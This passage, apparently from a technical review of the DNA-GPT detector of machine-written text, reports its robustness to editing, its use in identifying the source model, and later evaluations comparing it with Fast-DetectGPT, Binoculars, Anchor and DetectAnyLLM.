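People often edit a model's output before using it. To simulate this, the researchers took 100 of GPT-4's Reddit answers and used the gap-filling model T5-3B to replace randomly chosen five-word stretches. As the share replaced rose from 10% to 20%, 35% and 50%, DNA-GPT's AUROC fell only from 99.09% to 98.48%. Both trained detectors got much worse once the share passed about 30%.

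This is good evidence that DNA-GPT can tolerate scattered changes, but a full paraphrase is a harder test. T5 left the words it didn't replace unchanged and in the same order. If an editor replaces half of a text's five-word blocks at random, about a quarter of neighbouring pairs survive intact. That leaves many runs of 10 original words, and the BScore requires a run of only four. Someone who rewrites every sentence can remove nearly all such runs while keeping the meaning. The results for revised text also omit the share detected at a 1% false positive rate. In other tests, that share fell sharply while AUROC barely changed.

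If a model writes the first half of a text and a person writes the second, DNA-GPT's usual cut leaves only the person's words for comparison. The researchers split such texts into two windows, tested each separately, and flagged the whole text if either window exceeded the threshold. They tested this method on Reddit answers and news articles by gpt-3.5-turbo, with a human-written second half attached. DNA-GPT outperformed both trained detectors, which the researchers ran on the whole text because the windows were too short for them.

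The simulated texts were simpler than real collaboration, since each changed author only once, halfway through. Using more windows would find smaller machine-written sections but would also make human texts more likely to be wrongly flagged. With a 1% false positive rate per window, the rate for the whole text can reach nearly 2% with two windows and nearly 10% with 10.

### Finding which model wrote a text

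Yang and colleagues also proposed using DNA-GPT for "model sourcing", or identifying which model wrote a text. The tester runs the same procedure with each candidate model and ranks the scores. If each model has a distinctive wording, the true source's output should match the text best.

They tested this on pairs of models, using Reddit answers and news articles. In this table a false positive is a text from one model that the test attributes to the other:

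| Models compared | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo and LLaMa-13B | 99.91% | 99.00% |
| GPT-4 and LLaMa-13B | 99.84% | 94.00% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-NeoX-20B | 99.77% | 92.55% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 | 96.77% | 46.00% |
| LLaMa-13B and GPT-NeoX-20B | 86.99% | 45.60% |

The test easily distinguished an OpenAI chat model from an open base model. Similar models were much harder to tell apart, and in both such pairs the test missed more than half of the texts at a 1% false positive rate. A practical investigation may well have to distinguish similar models, such as two versions from one company.

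The paper describes the task as choosing among four models but reports no four-way test. Choosing among many candidates is harder than separating two. If the true source outscored each rival 97% of the time, and the comparisons were independent, it would outscore all of nine rivals only 76% of the time. At 87% per rival, it would do so 29% of the time.

Scores from different models may not be comparable. A model that often repeats itself could produce a high BScore on text from a closely related model, while a more varied model could produce a low BScore on its own text. A tester would need to calibrate each candidate's scores on texts of known origin before ranking the models. Some model always ranks first, even if the true source is not on the list or a person wrote the text.

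### Length and model type

Yang and colleagues tested DNA-GPT only on texts of about 1,000 to 2,000 characters, or roughly 170 to 330 English words, which is shorter than many student essays. They warn that it may be inaccurate on much shorter or longer texts. They also limit their claims to decoder-only models such as GPT, in which a single network predicts each token from the ones before it.

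## Independent tests and later methods, 2023 to 2026

Researchers who tested DNA-GPT after 2023 mostly ran it as one baseline among many. They usually had a small open model regenerate the text, regardless of which model had written it. This takes little compute and suits a tester who does not know the source, but Yang and colleagues designed DNA-GPT to check whether a suspected model wrote a text by comparing the text with that model's own continuations.

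*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* was the only one of four evaluations from 2025 and 2026 to regenerate text with the model that wrote it, Llama-3.2-3B, a small base model from Meta. Fu, Guo and Li (2025), in *DetectAnyLLM*, used GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, on text from 17 newer models. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*, used the even older GPT-2. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, ran DNA-GPT on machine-written peer reviews with a testing toolkit's default settings.

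### When the true source regenerates the text

The sampling study started from 2,000 human texts in 11 genres. Llama-3.2-3B wrote 37 counterparts to each, under different sampling settings. The researchers then had the same model regenerate text at temperature 0.7 and counted shared n-grams, as in the black-box version of DNA-GPT. For comparison, they ran two detectors that use token probabilities, Fast-DetectGPT (described below) and Binoculars. Binoculars divides a text's log-perplexity under one model by a baseline that measures how improbable a second model's predictions are under the first.

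| How Llama wrote the text | DNA-GPT (AUROC) | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, limit 0.3 | 93.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 86.9% | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 69.7% | 94.2% | 99.2% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 49.0% | 87.3% | 94.5% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 16.9% | 36.9% | 2.0% |

Regenerating at temperature 1 changed DNA-GPT's results by only a few points.

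At high temperatures, Llama's output turned into nonsense that shared almost no wording with a new continuation. Human texts still shared some stock phrases with theirs, so they usually scored higher. Reversing the score could catch the nonsense but would fail on text generated at lower temperatures.

The result at temperature 0.7 is harder to explain, because Yang and colleagues used the same temperature and reported AUROCs above 99% for Reddit answers from gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. One likely reason is that those models were instruction-tuned, which makes output less varied, and Llama-3.2-3B was not. The procedure may also have differed. The study describes DNA-GPT as prompting a model to "rewrite an excerpt", whereas the original method asks for a continuation, and a base model is not trained to follow an instruction to rewrite. The researchers took the poor results as a sign that they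 were "too far from the intended setup". Their table is good evidence that n-gram overlap disappears as sampling becomes more varied, but much weaker evidence about how DNA-GPT performs on a chat assistant.

### When another model stands in

If a model's owner has withdrawn it, as OpenAI planned to do with text-davinci-003 in January 2024, testers have to regenerate the disputed text with a substitute model.

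Using a substitute model changes what the WScore measures. Because an essay by Anthropic's Claude is not a sample from GPT-2, the score measures only how probable the essay is under GPT-2, relative to GPT-2's own writing. It also cannot identify which of several other models wrote the essay.

If so, DNA-GPT with a substitute should do well mainly where plain log-probability does, and the published results roughly follow this pattern. Wu and colleagues define their version of DNA-GPT as the difference between average log-probabilities per token. Fu and colleagues also scored the texts with a model's token probabilities, which suggests they used the WScore.

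| Machine texts | Substitute | Plain log-probability (AUROC) | DNA-GPT (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student-style essays by six models | GPT-2 | 96.17% | 96.25% |
| Abstracts, news, stories and Yelp reviews by three models | GPT-2 | 72.20% | 67.79% |
| New passages by 17 models | GPT-Neo-2.7B | 49.36% | 57.33% |
| Human passages that 17 models polished | GPT-Neo-2.7B | 46.53% | 47.71% |
| Human passages that 17 models rewrote | GPT-Neo-2.7B | 43.37% | 44.53% |

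The first two rows come from Wu and colleagues and the other three from Fu and colleagues. DNA-GPT's AUROC varies by more than 50 points, but it is always within eight points of the AUROC of a method that uses no regeneration. Most of the variation therefore comes from the texts and the substitute model.

The essays were an easy case. They belonged to a single genre, and models such as ChatGPT, Dolly and ChatGLM wrote them from prompts based on real student essays. Fu and colleagues made their benchmark, MIRAGE, harder. Its passages are only 90 to 220 words long and come from five kinds of source, and 13 of its 17 models are proprietary. To write new passages, the models received the first 30 tokens of a human text. The researchers also asked for a writing style chosen at random from a list of 16, to make the output less uniform.

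DNA-GPT's result on the essays also varied unexpectedly with the training data. Wu and colleagues set aside a tenth of the texts for training and repeated the experiment with training essays from different models. DNA-GPT's average AUROC was 96.25% after training on ChatGPT's essays but 51.69% after training on ChatGPT-turbo's. Plain log-probability averaged 96.17% each time, as expected of a score with nothing to train. The original DNA-GPT has no trained part except its threshold, which does not affect AUROC, so the drop probably comes from something in the implementation tested.

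### Smoothing the token scores

Wu and colleagues were mainly interested in improving existing detectors. A detector that uses token probabilities normally adds up or averages its scores for individual tokens, and random sampling makes those scores noisy. The researchers found that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, and that scores near the start of a text are especially erratic. They used both patterns to correct the scores:

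1. Convert each token's score into a probability that the token is machine-written.
2. Adjust that probability according to those of the tokens on either side, and repeat this 10 times.
3. Give little weight to roughly the first 30 tokens.
4. Combine the corrected scores as the original detector would.

The correction has four learned numbers, which set how strongly neighbours influence each other. After training on ChatGPT's essays, it raised DNA-GPT's average AUROC from 96.25% to 98.64%. At a 1% false positive rate, it raised the share of machine essays caught from 49.8% to 80.6%. On the mixed collection of abstracts, news, stories and reviews, the share of machine texts caught at the same rate rose only from 28.9% to 32.2%.

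The improved version is no longer training-free because it needs labelled human and machine texts. It also needs a score for every token, so it cannot be used to improve the BScore.

### Peer reviews at a low false positive rate

Yu and colleagues built a collection of 788,984 peer reviews for two machine-learning conferences, half written by people and half by five language models. In their main tests, the human reviews all predated ChatGPT's release. They chose each detector's threshold on one set of reviews, aiming for a 1% false positive rate, then applied it to another set.

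DNA-GPT was one of 18 existing detectors in the comparison. The main results omit any detector that caught fewer than 1% of the machine-written reviews, and DNA-GPT is missing for all three commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). It is also missing for two open models, where the cut-off was 10%. Binoculars caught 45.2% of GPT-4o's reviews, 85.5% of Gemini's and 77.0% of Claude's.

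The toolkit applied the same default settings to reviews from all five models, so a single regenerating model could have written at most one group of reviews. The result shows that DNA-GPT is a poor general-purpose detector when run this way, but not whether GPT-4o would reproduce the wording of its own reviews. To do so, GPT-4o would have to continue a review from its opening without seeing the paper being reviewed, which Yu and colleagues consider a basic weakness of DNA-GPT in this setting.

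### Edited and paraphrased text

DNA-GPT did slightly worse than guessing on the polished and rewritten passages in MIRAGE. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 3.1% of the polished passages and 2.5% of the rewritten ones. Plain log-probability also had AUROCs below 50%, which means the models' revisions tended to make the text less probable under GPT-Neo. A detector that treats high probability as a sign of machine writing will fail on such text.

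DNA-GPT's performance also varied widely by subject. On an older test set of human texts that GPT-4o had polished, Fu and colleagues report an AUROC of 74.8% for stories, 49.7% for news and 31.5% for biomedical text.

These passages began as human writing, so they differ from machine text that someone has paraphrased to hide its origin. Wu and colleagues tested paraphrased machine text and report that their correction made detectors more robust in most settings, but they again used GPT-2 in place of the source model. None of the four evaluations tests DNA-GPT on fully paraphrased text using the true source model for regeneration, so the doubts about the 2023 revision test remain.

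### Sampling single tokens

Regeneration is slow. Ten continuations of 150 tokens require the model to generate 1,500 tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. Fast-DetectGPT, which appeared at the same 2024 conference as DNA-GPT, avoids this:

1. Run a scoring model over the candidate text once. At every position, this gives the probability of each possible next token after the words that actually came before.
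2. At each position, draw alternative tokens from those probabilities, but do not continue writing from them.
3. Subtract the average log-probability of the alternatives from that of the actual text.
4. Divide by the standard deviation of the alternatives' log-probabilities.

The score is

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the alternatives. The earlier example from gpt-4o-mini, where the next token was "show" (56%) or "My" (44%), shows how one token contributes. The average log-probability of a random draw is about −0.69. If the text has "show", with a log-probability of −0.58, it gains 0.11 before the division. If it has "My", at −0.82, it loses 0.14. A text that consistently uses tokens at least as probable as the model's own draws will have a high score.

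DNA-GPT's continuations can move on to a different argument, which adds noise to the comparison. Fast-DetectGPT compares alternatives at the same point in the same sentence. It had an AUROC of 77.7% on MIRAGE's new passages, 20 points above DNA-GPT with the same scoring model. However, it needs token probabilities and produces no matching phrases for a teacher to inspect.

DNA-GPT is also sensitive to sampling settings. Some systems apply a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. In the sampling study, a mild penalty of 1.05 reduced AUROC to 44.4% for Fast-DetectGPT, 20.5% for DNA-GPT and 7.1% for Binoculars.

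Fu and colleagues attribute part of these detectors' weakness to their small scoring models, which have limited knowledge and simple output patterns. They point to Glimpse, a 2025 method that lets the detectors use proprietary models by estimating probabilities that the models' interfaces do not reveal. The Glimpse paper reported better detection with the stronger models.

### Regenerating from the same source material

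Other methods also generate new text for comparison but do not cut the candidate text in two. Rewriting detectors have a model rewrite the whole text and measure how much it changes. Anchor, a method by Yu and colleagues for detecting machine-written reviews of papers, has a model review the same paper from a generic prompt, without using the candidate review. An embedding model then converts both reviews into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the detector flags the candidate if the two are similar enough. Since the source model is usually unknown, Yu and colleagues generated reviews with GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude and flagged a candidate if it matched any of the three.

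Anchor supplies the context that DNA-GPT lacks when the original prompt is missing, and it does not require shared wording. At a target false positive rate of 1%, it caught 88.8% of GPT-4o's reviews, 86.5% of Gemini's and 81.8% of Claude's. At a 0.1% target, it caught 63.5% of GPT-4o's reviews, while Binoculars caught 17.1%. At the 1% target, it caught only 36.8% of reviews from Llama 3.1 but 92.1% of those from Qwen 2.5, neither of which was among its three generating models.

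Yu and colleagues also asked a model to edit human reviews to different degrees. At the 1% threshold, Anchor flagged 2.6% of the minimally edited reviews, 9.7% of the extensively edited ones and 82.3% of the maximally edited ones. When GPT-4.1 expanded bullet points from human reviews into full text, Anchor flagged 18.6% of the results. The researchers suggest this use could be legitimate because the ideas are still the reviewer's.

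The method works only when the tester has the document that the text responds to. That is true of peer reviews and many school assignments, but not of a typical social media post. A similarity score between two reviews is also harder for an accused person to check than a list of matching phrases.

### Trained detectors after 2023

Yang and colleagues expected trained classifiers to fall behind as new models appeared, and older classifiers did. Two detectors that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2's output had AUROCs of 55.2% and 47.2% on MIRAGE's new passages.

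A more recent training method worked much better. Fu and colleagues trained Fast-DetectGPT's scoring model to push the score towards zero for human text and towards a high positive value for machine text. Earlier training methods were also designed to keep the scoring model close to its original behaviour. Fu and colleagues dropped that requirement because a detector does not need to generate good text. The resulting detector, DetectAnyLLM, had AUROCs of 95.3% on new passages, 93.0% on polished ones and 92.3% on rewritten ones. No training-free method in the comparison exceeded 78% on any of the three.

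Such results may not carry over to unfamiliar human writing. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, a classifier trained on a mixture of sampling settings was at least 95% accurate on every setting tested. When the researchers replaced the human test texts with news articles from another collection, average accuracy fell to 72%. Only the human texts had changed, so the additional errors were human articles that the classifier labelled as machine-written.
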